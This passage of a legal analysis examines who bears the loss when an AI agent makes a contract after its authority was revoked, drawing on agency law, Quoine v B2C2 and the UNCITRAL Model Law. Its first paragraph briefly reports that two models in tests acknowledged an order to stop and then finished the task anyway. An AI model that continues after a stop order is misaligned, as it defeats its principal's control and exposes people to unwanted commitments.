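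The rules on apparent authority apply fairly well to AI agents, because they depend on what the principal did and what the third party could reasonably believe, not on what the agent is. The rules on actual authority apply poorly, because they depend on what the agent believed and whether it had notice, and it is hard to say what either means for a language model. For example, two models in Munirathinam's tests mentioned an order to stop and then finished the task anyway. A court would probably look instead at what the person or company running the software knew.

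Singapore's Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold at about 250 times the market price to other customers' automated accounts. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader sued. The court asked what the trader's programmer had known, because the programs did only what people had written them to do. It ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel. That test is harder to apply to a model whose developers couldn't have predicted the particular booking.

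The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) avoids the question of what software knows in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. The Model Law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed, or otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under a further provision, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

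For the hall, this probably leads to the same result as apparent authority. The company may not have expected a purchase twenty minutes after cancelling, but the venue couldn't have known that. The weak point is the word "uses", because a company that has revoked an agent's grant can argue that it no longer uses the agent for that purpose. The venue can reply that the company started the agent and failed to stop it. The venue's argument seems stronger the more control the company still has over the software, and weaker if an attacker has taken it over.

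No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a contract after its grant has expired or been revoked. Courts also do not seem to have ruled on whether an expiry time in a token is notice to everyone who receives the token, or whether telling an authorisation server about a revocation counts as telling the services that rely on it. The likely results given here are therefore inferred by analogy.

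### The case against each side

The main reason for placing the loss on the principal is that it chose the agent, benefits from it and is the first to know that the agent's authority has ended, so it can warn the venue more easily than the venue can ask. Another reason is that when recipients can't trust a completed payment, they delay, demand cover or refuse to deal with smaller firms, as happened in the summer of 1974.

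*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) adds an economic argument, using a model of a user, the provider of the user's agent, and a platform where the user has an account. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the provider invests too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. Making the agent's side pay for that harm would correct this. The paper itself proposes protecting an agent's access only if the agent meets certain standards, including obeying a revocation. It covers access to accounts, not unwanted contracts, and its simulations illustrate the model rather than estimate real losses, so it supports the principle more than any particular rule.

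There are good reasons to place some losses on the counterparty instead. A venue's software can easily check an expiry time, but a venue that never pays for its mistakes has no reason to build the check or accept revocation notices. Many principals will be ordinary consumers, who can't inspect their agent and may not learn for hours that someone has hijacked it. If sellers could always keep the sale, a dishonest one could profit by steering agents into buying after their authority had ended.

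Dividing the loss by notice addresses most of these points. The principal bears the loss from anything that happens before the counterparty has notice that the agent's authority has ended, and the counterparty bears the loss from anything it accepts afterwards. This gives the principal a reason to send notice quickly and the counterparty a reason to read it. But the rule is hard on a consumer whose agent has been hijacked. In that case, it may be better for the provider that failed to secure the agent to bear the loss than either side.

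The rule also leaves a risk of loss while a notice is on its way. Suppose the company revokes the grant at 16:00:00, the venue accepts the order at 16:00:02, and the notice arrives at 16:00:04. Neither side was careless, but under a notice rule the company must pay the $9,000 unless the venue agrees to cancel, even though the company revoked the grant first. The two could settle this in advance, since the Model Law gives priority to a procedure they have agreed on. They might name one address for revocations, make a notice effective when it arrives there, and allow free cancellation for ten minutes after any booking an agent makes. If the company then cancelled at 16:00:04, it would lose nothing, and the venue would have kept the hall off sale for two seconds longer than necessary.
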